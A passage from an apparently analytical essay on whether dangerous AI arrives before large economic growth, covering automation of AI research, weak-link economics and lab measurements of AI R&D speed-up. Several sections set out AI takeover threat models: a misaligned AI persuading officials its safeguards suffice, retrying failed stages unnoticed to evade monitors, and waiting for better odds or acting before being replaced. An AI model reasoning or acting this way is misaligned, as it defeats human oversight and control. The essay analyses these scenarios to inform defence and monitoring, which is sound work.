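While AI workers are scarce, it makes more sense to compare these figures per worker. Raising all labour by 1% takes about 20 times as many workers as raising R&D labour by 1%, measured by pay. If research staff account for the whole effect of R&D, each extra worker adds four times as much to output in R&D as elsewhere (20 × 0.12 = 2.4, compared with 0.6). If they account for half of it, each adds twice as much. An ordinary company would ignore much of this advantage because the benefit goes to others, but an AI developer that improves its own models keeps more of it.

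Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is hard to automate. An American occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that six of these, such as writing articles and applying for grants, need only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic or mathematics. The other eight include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. Only one of the five most important tasks is among the six, and the six make up 40% of the job when weighted by the survey's importance scores.

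The count reflects Erdil and Barnett's own guesses about the reasoning models of early 2025. Some of the eight tasks, such as planning a study, depend more on staying organised over long periods than on physical work, and agents have since become much better at long projects, at least in software. Medical scientists are also a poor stand-in for AI researchers, because their work includes physical tasks, such as preparing tissue samples, that AI research doesn't require.

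From these two arguments, Erdil and Barnett predict that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do everything a researcher does. They expect waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale before growth or science becomes explosive. They therefore think it is a mistake to assume that public opinion will stay the same until then. They also doubt that automated AI research could by itself cause runaway progress, since experiments need computing power as well as ideas.

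Oscar Delaney's reply to the essay accepted much of the economics but argued that AI research in particular would be easy to automate early. The first AI systems able to replace a remote worker may be expensive to run, so companies will use them where salaries are highest, and AI researchers are very highly paid. Few regulations require a human to do AI research. AI companies also understand their own research better than any other kind of work and have years of internal records to train on.

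Delaney's most interesting reason is that mistakes do less harm in research than in surgery, where one bad step can ruin the result, as in O-ring production. In research, the best idea counts for far more than the number of bad ones, so an unreliable AI that is occasionally brilliant can still be very useful. This holds only if somebody can tell the good ideas from the bad ones quickly and at little expense. Much AI research meets that condition, because a researcher can run the new program and measure the result, though not when an experiment ties up thousands of chips for weeks.

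Delaney also distinguishes economic value from strategic importance. Automating retail work might add more to output than automating research on chips, cyberattacks and weapons, but automating that research would add more to a country's power, so rival governments may push it first. This is a serious gap in the case for ordinary jobs being automated first. Even if automated research produces only a tenth of AI's economic value, it could produce a dangerous system before the other nine tenths arrive. Delaney thinks it more likely than not that automated AI research will be the most important development and that broad automation will follow from it.

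In a November 2026 podcast debate with Daniel Kokotajlo (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that AI research will accelerate out of control within three years on a roughly fixed supply of computing power. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave plenty of time for waves of job losses. But even on his figures, the chance that a dangerous system comes before those waves is too high for a government to ignore.

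### Must AI learn on the job?

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automated research might not be enough, because nobody gets good at most things without practice, and AI companies lack the data to let their models practise most things. The internet holds vast amounts of working code, but no comparable record of how people close an investment round or negotiate with a militia. It has mostly commentary and advice on these tasks, and training on that is like training a chess program on chess journalism instead of games.

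One reply to Reed is that future AI will learn from far fewer examples. He answers that even a thousandfold improvement is worthless where the relevant data don't exist. Another reply is that AI could practise in simulations, but Reed doubts that a system shut inside a data centre could tell whether it was really improving. He notes that on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, the people who maintain the programs would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accept. He also argues that no simulation can supply facts that don't exist yet, such as what millions of customers will choose when they see a new product.

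The last reply is that AI researchers could invent a method of learning quickly from experience, so that a new system would master the real world soon after leaving the data centre. Reed answers that they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method worked best. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. He argues that an isolated AI would become very good at its own tests but disappoint at everything else. If he is right, superintelligence in most fields would arrive only after companies had used AI throughout the economy, so people would have warning.

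Christiano disagrees. According to the summary of Patel's interview with him, he thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of controlling. Kokotajlo expects AI's need for large amounts of data to disappear once AI systems speed up research. Patel had spent a year and a half stressing the learning abilities that models lack, and Reed credits him with a version of the argument from deployment. But Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

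Reed's argument is also about superintelligence in every field, but a dangerous agent needs to excel only at some set of tasks that bring real power. He makes an exception for coding, where the training data contain the work itself and not just descriptions. Hacking has much the same advantage, because an attacker can practise on copies of real software. The need for practice is a better reason to expect delay in politics, warfare and business strategy, where feedback is slow and results depend on how other people respond.

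A model could also learn a great deal about running companies from deployment without adding much to national income. Its developer could collect data from a thousand trial projects or from a few businesses of its own, and Reed himself suggests that AI companies may take over industries one at a time.

### Does slow adoption leave time for control?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, using it in products, and spreading those products through society. People and organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from a new technology, and in high-stakes settings they demand evidence that it is safe. In their view, AI's power comes largely from what people let it do, so slow adoption gives people years to find faults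 and keep control.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical reply from the AI Futures Project, includes some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence. In the high-stakes areas they studied, organisations still relied on models with small sets of hand-picked features, rarely used more complex methods and did not use transformers, the design behind modern language models. They conclude that adoption in these areas lags decades behind innovation, largely because of safety. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

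The sepsis tool is good evidence that testing in the real world matters. It is weaker evidence that institutions are careful, since hospitals did use it. Even if they had refused, their caution would have limited only what AI did in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky that institutions will slow the spread of AI through the economy. They conclude that people will keep control, while he concludes that people will see no economic warning before AI becomes dangerous. They disagree about whether a dangerous AI would need anyone's permission to gain power. If it would need banks, armies and hospitals to give it authority, their reluctance would delay the danger as well as the economic change. But their reluctance would delay only the economic change if the AI could break into computers or improve itself inside the company that built it.

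Slow adoption also weakens Christiano's argument, which depends on companies using each new system soon after it appears. So someone who expects a visible boom to serve as a warning cannot also rely on decades of slow adoption to keep AI under control. If deployment lagged far behind development, people would have to learn about the danger by testing the systems directly, including those that developers use only internally.

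## Why might dangerous agents come before large economic effects?

World output can double only after millions of organisations have changed how they work, but an AI system trying to gain power might not have to wait for those changes. Daniel Kokotajlo made the best-known case for dangerous agents coming before large economic effects in December 2020, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, and called it a "strong opinion, lightly held".

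### One cause, two effects

Faster economic growth and the point of no return would both be effects of better AI. Kokotajlo doubts that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, could speed up the world economy within about twenty years. He compares forecasting AI from growth figures to forecasting fossil fuel use from the world's temperature. But the two effects may need different abilities, and may follow those abilities after different delays. Anyone who expects the two dates to be close together therefore has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

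He also gives a rough argument that growth is a poor measure of danger whether or not AI's important skills develop together. If the skills that bring power, such as strategy and persuasion, develop together with all the other important skills, AI would go quickly from doing everything badly to doing everything well, and the point of no return would probably come shortly before growth accelerated. If the skills develop separately, either event could come years before the other.

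That is a good argument against using growth as a measure, but it does little to establish which comes first if the skills develop separately. To argue that dangerous agents come first, Kokotajlo needs reasons to think that the dangerous skills come early or take effect quickly, and much of his essay is a list of such reasons.

### How danger could overtake growth

The simplest reason is the deployment lag. A company with a new robot has to test it, build factories and compete with firms that paid for their equipment long ago. Kokotajlo thinks this could take several years, and that a political or military takeover could take less time. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that physical automation will start later than cognitive automation and go more slowly. Data on physical work is expensive to collect, and robots improve more slowly than AI software and chips do.

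Growth might even fall at first. Matthew Barnett made this point in a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, quoting the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. They found that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly restructuring, which could initially reduce output and employment. For example, an insurer that spends a year rebuilding its claims department around AI has higher costs that year and nothing extra to sell.

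Even in the long run, a technological revolution can leave the growth rate roughly unchanged. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electric light, aircraft, antibiotics and the internet, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out. Those inventions may have kept growth from slowing down.

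Dangerous agents could also come before large economic effects because new AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI has to cost less than a worker to replace one, but a political faction could afford a single brilliant adviser at almost any price. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Running one copy around the clock would cost about $88 million a year, which many governments and companies could pay. Running a million copies for 2,000 hours each would cost $20 trillion a year, about a fifth of world output.

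The price would then fall. Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Together, these trends make AI at least 2.8 times cheaper each year, so the system's price would fall to $30 an hour in less than six years. Much could go wrong in that time. However, the systems of 2026 don't fit this pattern well. In the Remote Labor Index, even Claude Fable 5 could spend less than a quarter of the average professional's fee on each project. A much more capable successor could still be expensive at first.

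Hoarding would have a similar effect. In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep the best AI research off the market, so the economy would grow more slowly than it could. Private developers have a strong reason to sell their models, because the sales pay for the next ones. But they can sell one model while keeping a better one for themselves, and growth would then depend on the weaker model.

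Kokotajlo also thinks an AI may need to do surprisingly little to take the world past the point of no return. A misaligned AI that nobody is trying to stop can wait. If a developer's safety training has failed but most of its executives believe it worked, the AI only has to support them against the people who want more safeguards, whom Kokotajlo described in 2020 as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos".

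People could do the same thing with a narrow tool. If a company or government that dismissed the risk used its latest AI to win the public argument, then even before any dangerous agent existed, the world might lose its chance to prevent a catastrophe.

Finally, AI research could move so fast that its effects on economic growth always lag behind. If a new generation of research tools appears every six months and each takes three years to affect growth, six newer generations will exist by the time the first one's effect appears in the statistics, and any of those six could be dangerous.

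Kokotajlo argues that having so many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen. This is true, but several of them depend on the economy absorbing AI slowly. If businesses adopt it quickly, all of those scenarios become less likely, so the length of the list is weaker evidence than it seems.

In a review of the post, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano argued that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies could put each version to work in the months or years before a much better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but disagreed about how long the delay before AI products are put to work would be, and he still thought that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where the point of no return comes first.

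Two of Kokotajlo's scenarios show how badly growth can serve as a measure of danger:

- **Growth looks gradual, but control is already lost.** The $10,000-an-hour system persuades the government that its safeguards are good enough, and the point of no return passes. The system is still too expensive and too restricted to transform the economy at once, so world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. By Christiano's criterion, this is a slow takeoff.
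- **Growth looks sudden, but people had years of warning.** Businesses take years to deploy robots and driverless cars, although profitable AI products have already alarmed everyone. Growth then jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. By Christiano's criterion, this is a fast takeoff.

In both scenarios, the point of no return comes before growth accelerates. The scenarios differ in how much people know by then, but anyone using the growth figures to judge where people know more would pick the wrong scenario.

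### The conquistadors

European conquest is a precedent for people irreversibly losing control long before economic growth accelerates. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. Historians usually date the start of the industrial revolution to about 1760, and world growth became much faster only around 1850.

Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the changes that took 150 years, from 1700 to 1850, would take between 18 months and 15 years.

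Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, looked at how three small European forces managed it.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec empire | Inca empire | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean |
| Start | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
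| Local upheaval | Smallpox and revolt | Plague and civil war | No plague or civil war |
| Result | Took the capital in 1521 | Seized the emperor at their first meeting; Spain had full control by 1572 | Completed the plan by 1513 |

Better weapons helped, but Kokotajlo doubts that they were enough. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them to use it, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo also credits the Europeans' experience with strategy and diplomacy. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too.

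The comparison suggests that an AI takeover would be a war between two groups of people, one with AI advisers, rather than a war between people and robots. The group with the advisers would win, and by the end the advisers would be in charge. Kokotajlo thinks this could happen without new weapons if the AI were somewhat better at planning and persuasion than its opponents.

The obvious objection is that the conquests depended on disease. After readers including Barnett raised it, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long history books. He points out that plague didn't help Afonso. But Afonso captured only ports, so none of the three cases shows a whole empire being conquered without an epidemic. Kokotajlo also says that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

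The timing of the precedent is also open to question. Christiano raised this objection, and Kokotajlo takes it seriously. World growth may have looked ordinary in 1700, but some of the leading countries were already changing. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Someone watching the leading countries instead of the world average might have noticed something unusual much earlier.

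Another important difference is that Cortés's soldiers could live on local food and water, while an AI system runs on chips and electricity that people supply. For a long time, it would need those people's cooperation or ignorance. The conquest is good evidence that a small group with a modest advantage can gain control before it makes the world richer, but much weaker evidence that an AI would be in a position to do so.

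### Benefits need every link, harm may need only one

Charles Jones arrived at a similar worry through economics. His model with Christopher Tonetti implies that weak links could delay explosive growth for decades. Princeton BCF, a finance centre at Princeton University, took a more hopeful view in its summary of the work, suggesting that the delay might give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks.

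Jones used to find the delay reassuring as well. He reasoned that if weak links put powerful AI twenty or thirty years away, they would also delay an AI that could help build a dangerous virus. In a June 2026 interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he said he was probably more worried than a year earlier, because strengthening most of the links in a chain of twenty does little good while the others stay weak, but breaking any one makes the chain useless. The harms of AI could therefore come quickly even if the benefits took decades.

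His examples were attacks on the electricity grid and on banks' records of what their customers own. He thought that Mythos, then the latest model from the AI company Anthropic, could already hack computers about as well as the best humans.

Suppose a product needs *n* links, and let *c* be the chance that an AI succeeds at any one of them, whether it is trying to do the link's work or to break it. If the attempts are independent:

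Chance of doing every link = cⁿ

Chance of breaking at least one link = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

The table shows the results for twenty links.

| Chance of success at each link | Does all 20 | Breaks at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost zero | 18% |
| 5% | Almost zero | 64% |
| 50% | One in a million | Almost certain |
| 95% | 36% | Almost certain |
| 99% | 82% | Almost certain |

An AI that succeeds at each step of a long production process 95% of the time would still usually fail to deliver the product. One that succeeds only 5% of the time would be useless as a worker but would probably cause some damage.

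The table exaggerates the gap because firms don't have to wait for AI that can do the work of all twenty links. People can do the work that AI can't. Breaking a link may also be harder than doing its work. Many people can drive a train, for instance, but few could shut down a railway.

The task-based model also shows how much damage a broken link could do. Take a task that accounts for 2% of spending, which is roughly software's share of American GDP. With σ at 0.3, unlimited amounts of it would raise output by less than 1%. Now suppose an attack leaves only a tenth of it working:

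Y(new)/Y(old) = (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.1^q)^(1/q) ≈ 0.49, where q = (0.3 − 1)/0.3 ≈ −2.33

Output would fall by half. At σ = 0.5 it would fall by 15%, still far more than the 2% that unlimited software would add. A milder attack that removed half of the task would reduce output by only about 3% at σ = 0.3. The danger therefore comes more from severe damage to one essential service than from small disruptions to many.

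Backups help a great deal. If every link had a spare, an attacker would have to break both the link and its spare. With a 5% chance of breaking each one, the attacker's chance of breaking the chain would fall from 64% to 5%. This assumes that the main system and its spare fail independently. If both run the same software, one flaw may be enough to stop both.

Jones also worries about the number of potential attackers. He thinks the world has survived fifty years of nuclear weapons partly because so few parties have them, and asks what would happen if eight billion people each had a red button. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing it in a given year, somebody would almost certainly press it that year. A person misusing a narrow AI tool could cause this kind of disaster without any misaligned agent. Jones warns, for example, that someone could use an AI with superhuman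 programming skills to hack a virology lab.

### A takeover is also a chain

A long power cut would be terrible, but people could repair the grid and switch off whatever had attacked it. An agent could cause a lasting loss of control only if it succeeded at one task after another and then kept people from undoing what it had done.

Suppose a takeover needs ten stages. An agent with a 90% chance of success at each stage would complete all ten 35% of the time. An agent with a 5% chance at each would complete all ten about once in ten trillion attempts, although a 5% chance of breaking each link in a chain of twenty would give it a 64% chance of breaking at least one. In a takeover, Jones's argument favours the defenders, because they only have to stop one stage.

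Weak links are a good reason to expect AI to cause serious damage before large economic gains, but not to expect an AI takeover before those gains. A takeover and an economic transformation both require a long chain of steps, and which comes first depends on how many steps each requires and how many can fail without stopping it.

Repeated attempts make a takeover more likely. With a 35% chance each time, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 72% of the time. A failed attempt may also alert people, however. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failed attempt leads people to stop the agent for good. If the agent keeps trying until it either succeeds or is stopped, its overall chance is:

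P = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Chance that people stop the agent after a failure | 70% success at each stage | 90% success at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 84% |
| 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 90% | 3% | 37% |
| 100% | 3% | 35% |

Good detection reduces the weaker agent's chance of success from 23% to 3%. It is much less effective against the stronger agent, which would succeed more than a third of the time even if people always stopped it after one failure. Defenders would have to prevent the stronger agent's first attempt or make each stage of it harder.

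The agent's chance of success also depends on whether it can retry a failed stage unnoticed. If it could try each stage twice, its chance at each stage would rise from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing all ten from 35% to 90%. A company that monitors its agents closely enough to catch small failures could therefore be much safer than one that notices only a failed takeover.

A patient agent might not try to seize power until its chances were good. On Carlsmith's account, trying has to look better to the agent than its alternatives, and a 35% chance of success might not be enough. Waiting would give the economy more time to change first. But an agent that expected its developer to replace it within months would have less reason to wait.

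Kokotajlo would probably object that ten stages are too many. If the agent only had to keep people from opposing it, people might complete the rest of the takeover for it by giving AI control of more and more companies and weapons. With three stages, each with a 90% chance of success, the agent would succeed 73% of the time. No one knows how many stages a real takeover would need, and that number affects the result more than any other in these calculations.

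### When defenders have AI too

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws and fix them. But according to a commentary on Mythos at interest.co.nz, attackers are still likely to keep an advantage, because a hacker has to find only one flaw and even a very capable model probably can't find every flaw in every system. Models from rival countries may be worse overall but still find some flaws that the better model missed.

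Suppose an important system has 100 flaws and its owners use AI to fix 95 of them. If an attacker's AI has a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining five, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one. Fixing four more would reduce that chance to 20%. The last few repairs protect the system most, just as the last few weak links in the economy hold back most of its growth.

Institutions also respond slowly. An attacker can use a new flaw within minutes, but a hospital may have to test a fix and find a time when it can safely switch off its equipment. Better AI speeds up the search for flaws but may not speed up the hospital's repairs.

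Defenders also have some advantages. They can inspect their systems before anyone attacks, disconnect them in an emergency, and build several layers of protection so that an attacker who finds one flaw still has to get through the other layers. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each of three independent layers, the chance of getting through all three is less than 1%.

If the harms come first, governments will have to pay for all this protection before AI has made their countries much richer. Jones thinks they should spend far more than they do. American government agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. If the risk is spread over twenty years, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. Jones admits that this calculation ignores how well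 the spending would work, but he thinks a third of 1% of American GDP, or about $100 billion a year, would be easy to justify.

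## Will AI research be automated before the rest of the economy?

Most companies that automate their work lower their costs. An AI company that automates its own research also gets better AI, which can then take over more of the research. If this loop runs quickly, it could produce a dangerous general agent while the rest of the economy has hardly changed.

Automating AI research would barely change national statistics. In his 2023 model of AI progress, Tom Davidson estimated spending on AI software research at about $20 billion a year, or 0.02% of world output. Spending has risen since, but even fifty times that amount would be only 1% of world output. The official figure for AI research could even fall, because statisticians usually value a company's in-house research at cost, and AI might do the work for less.

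Faster research would bring forward both the capability to transform the economy and dangerous capability, and would probably shorten the time between them. It would shorten the deployment lag much less, because that depends on how quickly hospitals, banks and law firms can change. AI would therefore have less time to transform the economy before it became dangerous.

### Davidson's model

Davidson measures progress in "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. That increase would take just under six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. Davidson thought growth would probably be faster than fivefold a year and could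 reach a hundredfold.

AI could go from doing 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to 100% so fast because it would help with AI research. By the time AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in the whole economy, Davidson expected it to be doing 20% to 40% of those in AI research, which would speed up that research by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8. The help would grow as AI improved, and in his simulations it shortened the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5.

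The table shows how long he expected the crossing to take, for all cognitive tasks and for those in AI research alone. The probabilities assume that AI will be able to do every cognitive task by 2100.

| Time from 20% to 100% | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | No estimate |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

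The transition to automation takes longer for AI research than for the rest of the economy because it starts earlier. Davidson expected research to lead partly because it faces few regulations and AI companies have strong reasons to use their own systems. A company that thinks it can automate its research may even prefer improving its best model to selling it. Erdil and Barnett expect ordinary jobs to be automated first. They dispute that companies have such a strong incentive to automate research and that doing so would be easy.

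Davidson's figures suggest that AI would probably have some effect on the economy before it became dangerous, but that most of the automation could easily come afterwards. He gave only a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity while adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, though he called this estimate especially shaky. Automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks would add $3 trillion a year, and he expected a system that could disempower humanity to be capable of more than 60% of them, probably more than 85%. He also thought that, if AI were aligned, its actual use would take about ten years to spread from 20% of tasks to 95%.

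The crossing times in the table depend heavily on how hard it is to build AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's median estimate was that training such a system would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. If about 10³¹ were enough, the gap between the two marks would probably be smaller. He would then put the chance that the crossing takes less than a year at 40% instead of 25%, and less than three years at 70% instead of 50%.

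### Would a shortage of chips slow the research down?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI supplied unlimited research effort but no more chips, computing power would limit how much research sped up. The earlier formula for unlimited automation gives a speedup factor of 2^(0.7/0.3), or about five, if effort and computing power each account for half of costs and σ is 0.7. The table shows the speedup for other values of σ and for finite increases in effort.

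| σ | 10 times the effort | 100 times the effort | Unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

Ten times the effort makes research 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast, whichever value of σ is right, so early measurements at AI companies can't show much about the limit. Even a limit of five might not make anyone safe, since it would still allow five years of progress on algorithms in one year.

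In a 2025 reply, "Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?", Davidson argued that estimates of σ from ordinary industries are a poor guide to AI research. Researchers could adapt to scarce chips by running smaller experiments and choosing them more carefully. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

How quickly research gets harder could decide whether the loop speeds up or dies down. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes *k* times as much research as the one before, because the easiest ideas come first. Each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If we ignore experiments for the moment, each doubling takes less time than the last only if *k* is below 2. For example, if the first doubling takes six months and *k* is 1.5, the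 second takes four and a half months (6 × 1.5 / 2) and the third just over three. If *k* is 2.5, the second takes seven and a half months and every later one takes longer still.

If research also requires experiments, with σ at 1 and a fixed supply of chips, twice as many researchers make the work only √2 times as fast. The dividing line then falls to 1.41, so the loop is much more likely to die down. But if each doubling also halves the computing power an experiment needs, both inputs double and the line returns to 2.

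Whether experiments come to need less compute depends on what kind of discovery drives progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain comes from a few changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Such changes would be hard to confirm in small experiments. Better data might also account for most of the progress, and estimates of the speed of progress could shift by nearly a factor of ten under different statistical assumptions.

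### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to measure how automated AI research is. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. For the first measure, Anthropic grades each kind of task on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

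According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone. To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated Claude's level of involvement.

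The rise since February is striking, but the company used its own model to grade its own model. The 26% also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did that quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, output per researcher would rise by at most 35%. The gain would be larger if Claude also helped with the other tasks, but checking its work would reduce it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

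OpenAI has focused on how much its researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. But these figures measure what goes into the research, so eight hours that an agent spends on a useless experiment still count as a full day of agent time.

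The success rates are more informative. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether an agent had completed what a researcher asked, and grouped the requests by how long they would take a person. OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning.

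In November the company published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen, it found that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. This is an average, and success rates differ widely between checking training runs and writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably keep back many that they expect an agent to fail, so the success rate on a random sample of research work could be lower.

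OpenAI believes it now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Has automation made AI improve faster?

AI could do a large share of AI research without speeding up progress much, if the remaining work or the supply of chips limited the pace. The most direct evidence on this comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

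METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times the earlier rate. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. For models from all developers combined, the speedup is only 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Readers can't check much of the remaining evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D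 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to keep rival developers from using it.

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have helped researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from larger training runs. If each used to contribute one unit a year and the growth of training runs hasn't changed, doubling the total from two units to four means that algorithms now contribute three. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times.
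2. Research on algorithms needs both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast, the square of the speed-up in algorithms.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff similarly report that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as fast. This means that everything a person does, including reading, thinking and meetings, happens 12 times as fast, which is different from each person becoming a team of 12. Ryan Greenblatt calls this "serial labor acceleration" in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and in April he thought that even a factor of four was very unlikely.

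Cotra's answer depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.7, making algorithms improve three times as fast would take about 26 times the research effort. At σ = 0.5, no amount of effort would be enough, because even unlimited effort could only double the speed. So if METR is right about the doubling it reports and that AI caused it, chips are limiting research less than many economists would expect. Alternatively, AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

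Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, takes the second view. The 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff answered with emoji, and people who remember one spectacular afternoon may overstate their average gain. Tadepalli asks what researchers would give up to keep their AI. In Greenblatt's model, the speed of software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

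A sevenfold speed-up in labour is then worth as much as having about 11 times the computing power (7^(0.55/0.45)). A company with that speed-up should be willing to lose up to 91% of the chips it uses for experiments rather than give up its AI.

OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind in a November survey. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. In the same equation, that implies a labour speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 10% to 12% faster. The survey leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, but this matters little because METR was measuring acceleration since October 2025. The difference in company matters more. Still, asking researchers how much computing power they would give up probably produces better evidence than an emoji poll. Tadepalli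 expects the true gain to be somewhat above the survey's figure.

More computing power for experiments could explain much of the rest. If Anthropic's supply grew to twice its earlier trend, Greenblatt's model implies that overall progress would run 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips, and that counting those chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. On this account, AI still starts the process by making the extra chips worth buying. But a feedback loop that needs more chips each time is limited by how fast the company can get them, unlike one that runs on software alone.

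Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems.) Since much of the evidence is secret, outsiders can't tell whether METR looked for a shortage of chips and found none, or whether the shortage hasn't had time to appear. The public evidence is consistent with a speed-up from AI of about 1.1 to 2 times.

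### What do forecasters make of the acceleration?

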